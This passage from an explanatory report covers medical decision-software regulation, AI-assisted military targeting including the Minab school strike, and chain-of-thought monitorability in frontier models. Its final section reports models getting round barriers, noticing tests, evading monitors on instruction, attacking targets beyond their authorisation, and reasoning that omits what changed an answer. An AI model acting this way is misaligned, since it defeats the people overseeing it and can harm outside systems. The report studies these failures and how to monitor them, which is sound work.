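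| 3. Supports or gives recommendations to a clinician | Software fails if it gives a single recommendation or supports an urgent decision | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| 4. Lets the clinician independently review the basis | Required; urgent decisions fail | Still required; concern about urgent decisions now belongs here |

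The relief for single recommendations is enforcement discretion. The software may still legally be a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to make the company meet the requirements for one. A later commissioner could reverse this with new guidance.

Suppose laboratory results leave only one suitable antibiotic for a patient. Under the 2022 guidance, a program that named only that drug was a device, but it could be exempt if it also listed two inferior drugs. Companies therefore had a reason to add options that doctors would not choose. Under the new guidance, a company can name the one drug as long as the doctor can review why the program recommended it.

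The company will usually decide for itself that only one option is appropriate, because it doesn't have to show the FDA the product before selling it. If its developers have overlooked a reasonable second treatment, they will believe the product qualifies for the exemption. A doctor who sees one drug and a sensible reason for it may not think of the alternative either, which is the automation bias that worried the FDA in 2022.

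The change on urgency is easier to defend. Urgency matters because it leaves a clinician too little time to review the advice, so it belongs under the criterion on review. A sepsis alarm still fails that criterion and remains a device. The relief for single recommendations doesn't apply to it either, because that relief covers only software that meets the other criteria.

### Whether the new guidance weakened explanations

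The FDA kept its explanation requirement and may have given companies more reason to comply, because more types of products can now avoid device regulation by letting clinicians review the products' advice. But the agency gave up some of its own scrutiny of whether those products work.

This matters more because of HTI-5. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified removing the labels partly by saying that the FDA was responsible for the safety of algorithms. But the FDA does not review many of the decision tools in health records as devices, and the 2026 guidance is likely to increase the number it doesn't review. Suppliers of these tools are still supposed to let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, but no federal official checks that they do before the tools are sold.

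The suppliers had complained about both agencies. Three months after its letter to ONC, the EHR Association argued that the FDA was intruding on areas that ONC's certification programme already covered, and that this double oversight went beyond the Cures Act (HLTH (2025)). The association singled out the FDA's 2022 guidance. The law firm Cooley had made a similar argument about the FDA's authority two years earlier. By the end of 2026 the suppliers had obtained relief from both regulators. The association was "pleased" that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations (EHR Association (2026)).

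The legal criticism explains the FDA's change at least as well as competition does, because the agency was retreating from one of the conditions that critics accused it of adding to the Cures Act. Makary's remarks about Silicon Valley suggest a fear that regulation was too slow for the technology, but they don't show that companies that explained their advice were losing customers to companies that didn't.

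### Do explanations help clinicians catch mistakes?

The FDA's fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) tested a version of this assumption. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

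The participants first diagnosed two patients without help, with 73.0% accuracy. They then saw six patients with predictions from an AI model. For three patients the model was a standard one, and for the other three it had a deliberate bias, such as predicting pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. For a biased prediction, the map might highlight bones, which reveal a patient's age but not pneumonia.

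| Model shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by only about two points, which could easily have been chance. Participants had evidence that the model was using the wrong part of the picture, but they mostly followed the model anyway. About two thirds of them hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have helped.

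The experiment is good evidence against relying on heat maps, but it has little bearing on the two policies, because software that reads X-rays falls outside the Cures Act exemption and the ONC labels didn't contain heat maps.

A later study suggests that more persuasive explanations aren't necessarily safer. Prinster and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant part of the image marked, while others saw a similar image from the AI's training data. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked images were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When the advice was wrong, both groups were right only about a quarter of the time.

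The effect of explanations also varies among clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound scans. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's prediction and 14.3 days with both a prediction and an explanation. The last improvement could have been due to chance, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than with the prediction alone. The sample was far too small to show which kind of clinician benefits.

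Hur and colleagues (2025) studied software closer to the kind the FDA can exempt, because it didn't rely on images. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 doctors decided how much blood to order before an operation, then saw a program's recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers measured how far each doctor moved towards the recommendation. A doctor who first ordered two units, saw a recommendation of four and changed to three scored 0.5, because she had moved halfway.

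The average score, which measures how much doctors followed the advice, was 0.50 when they saw only the recommendation, 0.61 when they also saw a SHAP chart of the factors behind it, and 0.73 when the researchers added an explanation in clinical language. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to explain their products' advice well, as MYCIN's developers believed in the 1970s. But if the advice had been wrong, the best-explained version would have moved doctors furthest in the wrong direction.

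Training doesn't seem to solve this problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six cases with written recommendations from a chatbot to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose recommendations had no errors. The recommendations were fluent and easy to read, but doctors still needed enough knowledge and suspicion to find the errors.

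Another approach is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour et al., 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Inaccurate predictions reduced the clinicians' accuracy from 66% to 56%, and withholding those predictions restored it to 64%. But when clinicians learned that the AI had withheld a prediction, they missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without AI, perhaps because they assumed this meant nothing was wrong.

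## Military targeting, 2023 to 2026: faster strikes and an order to rewrite the rules

Since 2023, Israel and the United States have both used software that finds or ranks targets much faster than analysts can. Unlike with a Patriot battery in automatic mode, a person approves the strike, so the safety of civilians depends partly on what that person can find out about the software's recommendation. Clinicians often follow software even when it is wrong, and an officer who has to approve targets quickly has even less chance of noticing a mistake.

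### Lavender and the Gospel

Most of what the public knows about Lavender, an Israeli program for identifying militants, comes from an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. By their account, it learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for people who resembled them. Abraham also cites a book by the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit that describes a similar machine, which might use features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone or address. These can have innocent explanations, especially in a war, when families may move several times to escape bombing.

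The officers said the list reached 37,000 names at its peak, and that its length depended on where commanders set the cutoff score. After a check of several hundred names found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, the army reportedly let officers adopt its choices without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why it had picked someone. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check would not catch a man whom Lavender had mistaken for a militant. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who weren't militants.

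Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Five minutes each would take about 3,080 hours, which 20 officers could finish in roughly 20 eight-hour days. This estimate ignores the need to act before a target moves, but it suggests that the army had time for a longer review, unlike a Patriot crew with a missile coming towards it.

The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and says analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on a name despite that rule, so the denial doesn't establish how much checking they did. Records of individual approvals would help show this, but Israel hasn't published them.

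The Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, is less disputed. The Israeli military acknowledged in November 2023 that it used the system to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said earlier that year that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new technology produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting. That is about 730 times the old rate. Unless the number of reviewers grew nearly as much, each target must have received much less attention.

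Abraham's sources blamed the short reviews on commanders who kept demanding more targets. A technological race with the enemy can't explain them, because Hamas had no comparable software.

### Maven in the Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles and people in drone video. The current version, the Maven Smart System from the data company Palantir, combines many kinds of intelligence. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. In March, the deputy defence secretary made Maven a formal programme of record, which usually gives a project a lasting place in the budget, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS.

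Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate those attacks, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The average of about one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long officers considered each, because many people work on targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them months earlier. The time each reviewer spent on a recommendation would be more informative, but it isn't public.

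Before a strike, someone has to decide whether a site is military, how urgently to attack it and which weapon to use. Maven reportedly helped with the second and third decisions. If the first decision was wrong, a missile could hit the wrong place even if the software handled the other two perfectly. The explanation "Naval base, high priority, within missile range" might describe exactly how a program ranked a site, but it would be useless if the site had since become a school.

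A borrower who is refused a loan receives a letter and can dispute a debt that isn't hers, but the people inside a targeted building don't see the target file, so officers have to find any errors in it themselves.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. The navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard used other buildings on the block, which Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes as a lawful target. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, lawmakers put the reported deaths at no fewer than 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

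The evidence that the missile was American is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that it was, and that outdated targeting data might be to blame. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two officials who also said the United States was responsible, and a source told the Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings.

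The most serious allegation came from CNN in July. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in military databases that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared inside the platform that officers used to develop targets. If this is right, the software had displayed what the commanders most needed to know, and they went ahead anyway. Knight Capital's employees and the Citigroup trader had also received warnings that had no effect.

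The evidence about AI's role is weaker. Newsweek's account cites officials who blame over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both could be true, because people can rely too much on a program working correctly with old data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. An AI supplier may therefore be unable to explain a strike.

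Before the war, Hegseth dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The cuts removed people whose job was to look for this kind of mistake, though nobody has shown that they would have caught this one.

### The records an explanation would need

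An officer from outside US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated the strike and submitted a report in April, which Central Command then kept. CNN's sources said the Pentagon also hadn't ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that it was taking longer because the failures went back years. President Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

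Whether a conclusive report is possible depends on what the military recorded at the time and kept.

| Question | Record that could answer it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Why was the building on the target list? | The target file's full history, with the date of each image and the name of each analyst who checked it | Officials say the intelligence was outdated |
| Did anyone see the warnings? | A log of each alert, who opened it and who overrode it | CNN's sources say senior commanders bypassed them |
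| What did Maven recommend? | The data it received that day, the software version, the ranking and the suggested weapon | Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Did a language model contribute? | The text it received and the text it produced | Amodei doesn't know |
| Who approved the strike, and after how long? | Time-stamped approvals, legal advice and the estimate of civilian harm | No official account |

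Neither Palantir nor its critics can prove much without the stored data. With that data and the same version of the software, an investigator could test Maven much as a lender can test a credit model. She could enter the correct date of the last inspection, or relabel the building as a school, and see whether the building's ranking changed. If the date made no difference, the program did not account for the age of its intelligence, and the same fault could affect thousands of other targets. If the building dropped off the list, the fault lay in the data or in the decision to override the warning.

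The Pentagon's principle that military AI should be "traceable" is mostly about how developers build a system, so the military could satisfy it without keeping all these records. The law of war gives only a weak incentive to keep them. It allows for reasonable mistakes, and a log of warnings that a commander overrode could show that his mistake was unreasonable. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence already shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

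### "Speed wins"

Seven weeks before the war, on 9 January 2026, the Pentagon issued a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force, with "speed wins" as one of its principles. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the strategy orders the Pentagon's AI office to measure how quickly it deploys its main projects and report every month. Suppliers should be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release. One project aims to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years, and another is developing AI agents to help manage battles from planning to execution.

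The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Its list of possible "blockers" includes testing and evaluation, contracting, and hiring. Directive 3000.09, which calls for weapons technology that relevant staff can explain, is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. Whether it has done so isn't public.

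The 30-day target would make decisions harder to explain even if nobody waived a rule. A unit that spends four months learning when a model makes mistakes may receive several newer versions before it finishes, and some of what it learned will no longer be true.

The strategy kept some record-keeping. A companion memorandum reorganised the Pentagon's main data platform, partly so that the department could pass a financial audit, and Holland & Knight expects auditors to want better logs of decisions made with AI. The Pentagon may therefore end up with clearer records of why software approved a payment than of why it recommended a target.

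The strategy calls for commanders to build AI into plans, tactics and exercises, and exercises that don't make meaningful use of it could lose funding. If targeting procedures come to rely on software to sort the intelligence, officers will get less practice at sorting it themselves. They may then find it harder to notice when a recommendation makes no sense.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The January strategy also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, so suppliers could no longer forbid military uses that the law allowed. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,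 Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Anthropic's terms limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude but didn't give anyone a right to learn why Claude had produced a particular answer. A supplier could ban autonomous weapons and still sell a completely opaque model, and one that allowed any lawful use could keep excellent logs.

The dispute does show competition weakening a safeguard. OpenAI, Google and xAI had reportedly agreed to lift their own restrictions for military work on unclassified systems. A company that held out could lose sales to rivals that didn't, like the lender in the earlier game that is alone in keeping its explanations. But the pressure started with the customer, the Pentagon, which required companies to accept the new terms if they wanted its business. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, justified this by saying that the military might come to depend on a model and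 then find in an emergency that the supplier wouldn't let it be used.

The Pentagon has enough power as a customer to insist on better explanations too. It could use the same contracts to require every supplier to store its model's inputs and recommendations. Because all suppliers would have to comply, none would lose business by doing so.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. It also made the Pentagon's position in the Anthropic dispute general policy. Companies must not be able to disable or degrade a system that the military depends on, and agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though agencies can grant waivers of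 up to a year.

Trump's memorandum replaced one President Biden issued in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds that the new memorandum keeps the earlier language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops several layers of review before deployment. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, dismisses the passages on rights as lip service.

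Trump's memorandum still requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. An officer could meet this standard by noticing that a program had recommended striking a school and removing the school from the target list, without learning why the program recommended it. The memorandum doesn't mention explainability or traceability. This omission doesn't repeal the Pentagon's existing rules on either, but the president hasn't instructed the officials rewriting the directive to keep them.

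The update was due by 3 September. It was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version, including its clause on explainable technology, is apparently still in force. The Pentagon has moved faster on the weapons themselves. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and a memo of 30 November set a 7 January deadline for nominating its commander, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

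Even a strong new directive might not cover software like Maven. The current one applies to weapons that can select and attack targets, and Maven leaves the attack to people. CSIS wants the Pentagon to extend the definition to software that chooses targets and directs other weapons, because it expects such programs to act without an operator soon. If the definition still required the software to act alone, it would exclude the arrangement reported in Iran, where a person approves a program's recommendations. An explanation requirement would apply to those strikes only if it also covered recommendations.

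### What Congress asked for

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the 90-day deadline a week after Trump set it. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and on civilians in countries that host US forces. An enemy might trick a hastily deployed weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to close its bases or airspace to the United States. Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when software only recommends targets.

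This is a competitive argument for caution, based on the view that an unreliable weapon helps the enemy. The Patriot shootings in 2003 led US commanders to restrict the system, which had killed friendly airmen. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but a human was apparently in the loop at Minab too.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. The draft would write into law the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the directive's review process. It would also require systems to keep "records of target selection data and logic", and would create a central store of reports on failures and near misses. The Republican majority accepted this text, most of which came from a Democratic bill, while also urging the Pentagon to use the technology as much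 as possible.

The clause on records comes closer than anything else in these US proposals to requiring an explanation for each target. If it covered programs like Maven, it could supply several of the records missing from the public account of Minab, though it wouldn't give the victims' families a right to see them. The word "logic" is also ambiguous. In a program built on if-then rules, it means the list of rules that applied, but for a neural network, a contractor might offer an unreliable post hoc explanation. It would be safer to require the stored data and the model version as well.

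Enforcement is another weak point. The draft assigns the Pentagon's testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The bill hadn't reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in June, and talks on the final version were ongoing when the legal research group LawAI reviewed the drafts.

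Congress has already made one smaller change in the previous year's defence act, which includes a section on notifying lawmakers of waivers under Directive 3000.09. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists the section as enacted. The Pentagon can still waive the directive's reviews, but Congress should be more likely to find out.

### Rivalry with China, the war or the administration?

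American officials often justify faster adoption by pointing to rivals. Trump's memorandum says that competitors kept developing military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" while earlier administrations slowed the United States down. It doesn't name China or any other country. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any new policy must account for what adversaries are doing.

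CSIS makes the most detailed case, using Russia as its main example. Without the ethical and legal limits that Western armies accept, Russia has come closest to a fully autonomous drone, and it learns from every attack in Ukraine. CSIS argues that the United States can't keep up by deliberating, which is competitive pressure in the strict sense. The paper calls for less delay before deployment, but also for better explanations afterwards. It recommends reviewing how systems performed after each mission and praises tools that trace how a model reached a decision.

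Storing a program's inputs and outputs takes little time during an attack, while checking an old target file can take hours. Speed is therefore a much weaker reason to resist records than checks, as it is in algorithmic trading. The Senate committee evidently saw no conflict between keeping records and using more AI.

Wartime haste explains the reported failure at Minab better than rivalry with China does. CNN's sources described a rush to supply targets for the opening attacks, and the United States was not at risk of falling behind Iran in targeting software. But the war can't explain the January strategy or the earlier cuts to the civilian protection office, because both came before it. Both fit the administration's general dislike of procedural rules, which also led it to withdraw the CFPB's guidance on credit models and the labels on medical software.

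Rivalry probably explains much of the hurry to buy and deploy military AI. There is little evidence that it has weakened explainability requirements, because the Pentagon is not publicly known to have dropped any. A revised directive without the clause on explainable technology would be much better evidence of such an effect, particularly if officials said the clause had delayed a weapon that China already had.

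### International talks

An international agreement could reduce the pressure by binding rivals equally. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but decisions there require consensus and no treaty is in force. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging progress towards an agreement. The United States and Russia voted against it.

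A separate series of summits deals with military AI more broadly, including software that only gives advice. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in Spain endorsed non-binding principles. The United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones held back by them.

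That applies more to limits on weapons than to records. A country that refuses to deploy an autonomous drone may be at a disadvantage against one that deploys it. But a country could start keeping a private log of why its software recommended each target without waiting for a treaty, and doing so would give its enemies almost no advantage.

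## Frontier AI, 2024 to 2026: developers and readable reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. No law required the model to work this way. Writing out the intermediate steps makes a model better at hard problems, and the readable text, called a chain of thought, is a by-product. OpenAI decided not to let users read this text.

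Suppose someone asks such a model how many tables she needs to seat 150 wedding guests, 12 to a table. It might write "150 ÷ 12 = 12.5, so round up" and answer 13. If she adds that she thinks the answer is 14, it might answer 14 and write that a spare table is sensible in case extra guests turn up. That reasoning looks fine, but it leaves out her guess, which changed the answer. Nobody could discover this from the second chain of thought alone, but they could by running the question with and without her guess, much as a lender can rerun an application with one entry altered.

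A chain of thought is more than a post hoc explanation, because the language model writes it before the answer and uses it to reach that answer. But it is less complete than the workings of an interpretable model, because much of the language model's calculation is numerical and never appears as text.

### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, a programmer who builds on these models, quotes OpenAI's explanation for hiding o1's chain of thought from users. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the reasoning, and that it didn't want users to see an "unaligned" chain of thought. Willison, who disliked the decision, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their own models on OpenAI's reasoning, a practice developers call distillation.

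In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that the company had hidden its models' reasoning mainly to protect that reasoning from pressure during training, and that preventing distillation was secondary (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in giving this account, but the safety argument makes sense on its own. If customers could read the reasoning, some would complain about offensive or embarrassing passages, and OpenAI would be tempted to train the model to write more presentable reasoning. The text would then be worse evidence of how the model reached its answers.

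Both reasons favoured the same decision, so the decision can't show which mattered more. Competition evidently didn't force every company to decide the same way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists three rival models whose full reasoning was accessible: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and a version of DeepSeek R1.

Hiding the reasoning made o1-preview less legible to the public but not to OpenAI, whose staff and software could still read all of it. Outside investigators are somewhere in between, because they see what the company lets them see. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, who led one of the outside investigations for the nonprofit Redwood Research, said that a lack of written reasoning "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according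 to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

Other outsiders have had less access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, and could read its reasoning for two of them. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared some of its results with those of an older model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

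### A request from researchers at rival laboratories

In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta joined academics and safety organisations in asking developers to protect readable reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why reading a model's reasoning can work. Nearly all frontier models use the Transformer design, which passes information up through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text. Information from the top layers can get back to the bottom only as text the model has already written. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for the layers to handle must therefore pass through the written reasoning, or chain of thought.

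On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. Monitoring that reasoning is then less dependable, because the model could reach the same answer without writing it out. Korbak and colleagues thought the most dangerous behaviour would probably require long planning, and so would leave written reasoning to monitor. Even on a hard task, however, a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning.

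They also described how developers could lose this form of oversight. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, might let the model's reasoning drift from ordinary English unless developers also reward readability. Training the reasoning to look good could make it less accurate. A new design might also let a model do long calculations without writing anything, which is called latent reasoning.

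Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a model became harder to monitor during training, its developer might use an earlier version. If a developer released a model whose design left no readable reasoning, it might document that decision.

The recommendations were not binding. The signatories wrote as individuals, without committing their employers, and set no minimum score or penalty. Much of their advice concerned what developers "might" do. Some of this caution was deliberate. They worried that a firm promise to preserve reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods, and they accepted that a small loss of monitorability might be worth a dramatic improvement in a model's behaviour. They took no position on showing reasoning to users, because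 showing it could increase the pressure to make it look safe. They asked for models to stay legible to the companies that build them, and their request gave nobody else a right to an explanation.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of 13 tests covering 24 simulated settings. In each test, one AI model does a task and a second, acting as a monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Some tests add a hint to the first model's question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. Others use maths problems that can be solved in only a few ways, or coding tasks where OpenAI can measure independently whether the model cheated.

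The main score is roughly the rate at which the monitor catches the behaviour multiplied by the rate at which it correctly raises no alarm when the behaviour is absent. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it never clears honest work.

OpenAI found that monitors did far better in almost every setting when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning made models only slightly harder to monitor, though OpenAI warned that more reinforcement learning might change this.

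OpenAI's most important finding for competition is what it calls a "monitorability tax". A small model that reasons at length can often match a larger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor because it writes out more of its reasoning, but it uses more computing power. A developer that chose the small model would therefore spend more on every question than a rival that chose the large one. Lenders' cost of giving reasons is trivial by comparison, mostly postage and paperwork. OpenAI suggested that developers might have to accept the extra expense as models take on riskier work, but didn't commit to doing so itself.

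In March 2026 OpenAI promised to publish results for monitorability and a related measure, controllability, in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It made the promise in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, and said it would start with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Controllability is how reliably a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. Low scores are reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning is less likely to be able to disguise it. None of the 13 models OpenAI tested scored above 15.4%.

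Like the labels on hospital prediction tools, these figures describe a model in general and can't explain any particular answer. But a regulator required hospital suppliers to publish their labels, whereas OpenAI could stop reporting monitorability at any time.

### GPT-6 Astra: better behaved and harder to read

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported the results, as it had promised. The company found a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, but Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model respects its users' intentions and limits. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) compared the two trends to a seesaw.

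The first three rows below come from OpenAI's own tests, and the last two from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examined Astra before its release.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or barrier in office tasks | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
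| Followed instructions about the form of its reasoning | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on maths problems without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The time horizon in the last row measures a problem's difficulty by how long it takes people to solve. Astra could solve about half of the competition problems that take people 31 minutes without writing any reasoning. The institute warned that this figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a paper by outside researchers, used a wider range of tasks and reached a similar estimate, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had previously expected models to reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade.

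Most of the fall in monitorability came from Astra's shorter reasoning. With both models at the medium setting, Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the difference in monitorability disappeared.

Some of the problem remained. In one test, adding a patient's opinion to a health question changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for them. Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so the text users could read had become more informative while the hidden reasoning had become less so.

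OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when testers told it to. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it escape them, but didn't test whether it would succeed.

The evidence of better behaviour is harder to interpret because some of it relies on the same reasoning. OpenAI counted misbehaviour in the coding tasks by having a monitor judge Astra's chain of thought. If Astra wrote down less of what it was doing, the count could have fallen without any improvement in behaviour. The office and workplace tests are better evidence because they depend mainly on what the models did.

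Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so Astra may behave worse when nothing suggests a test. But OpenAI found that Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test. Apollo found so many signs of test awareness in its own tests that it didn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

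Results also varied with the test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was extremely hard. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. In the UK institute's simulation of a similar situation, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't specify whether it could use the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

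OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that good behaviour is the main protection and monitoring only an additional one, and that Astra's better behaviour justified the release. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates other software. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this required "significant compute cost". These monitors have access to actions as well as reasoning, and work considerably better than monitors with access to reasoning alone.

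OpenAI measured monitorability, published the results and weighed them against other evidence, which was roughly what the 2025 joint paper had recommended. Because the paper had set no minimum, OpenAI could follow its advice and still release a model that was much harder to monitor. In the system card, OpenAI promised that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but didn't specify the limit.

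### Recurrent depth

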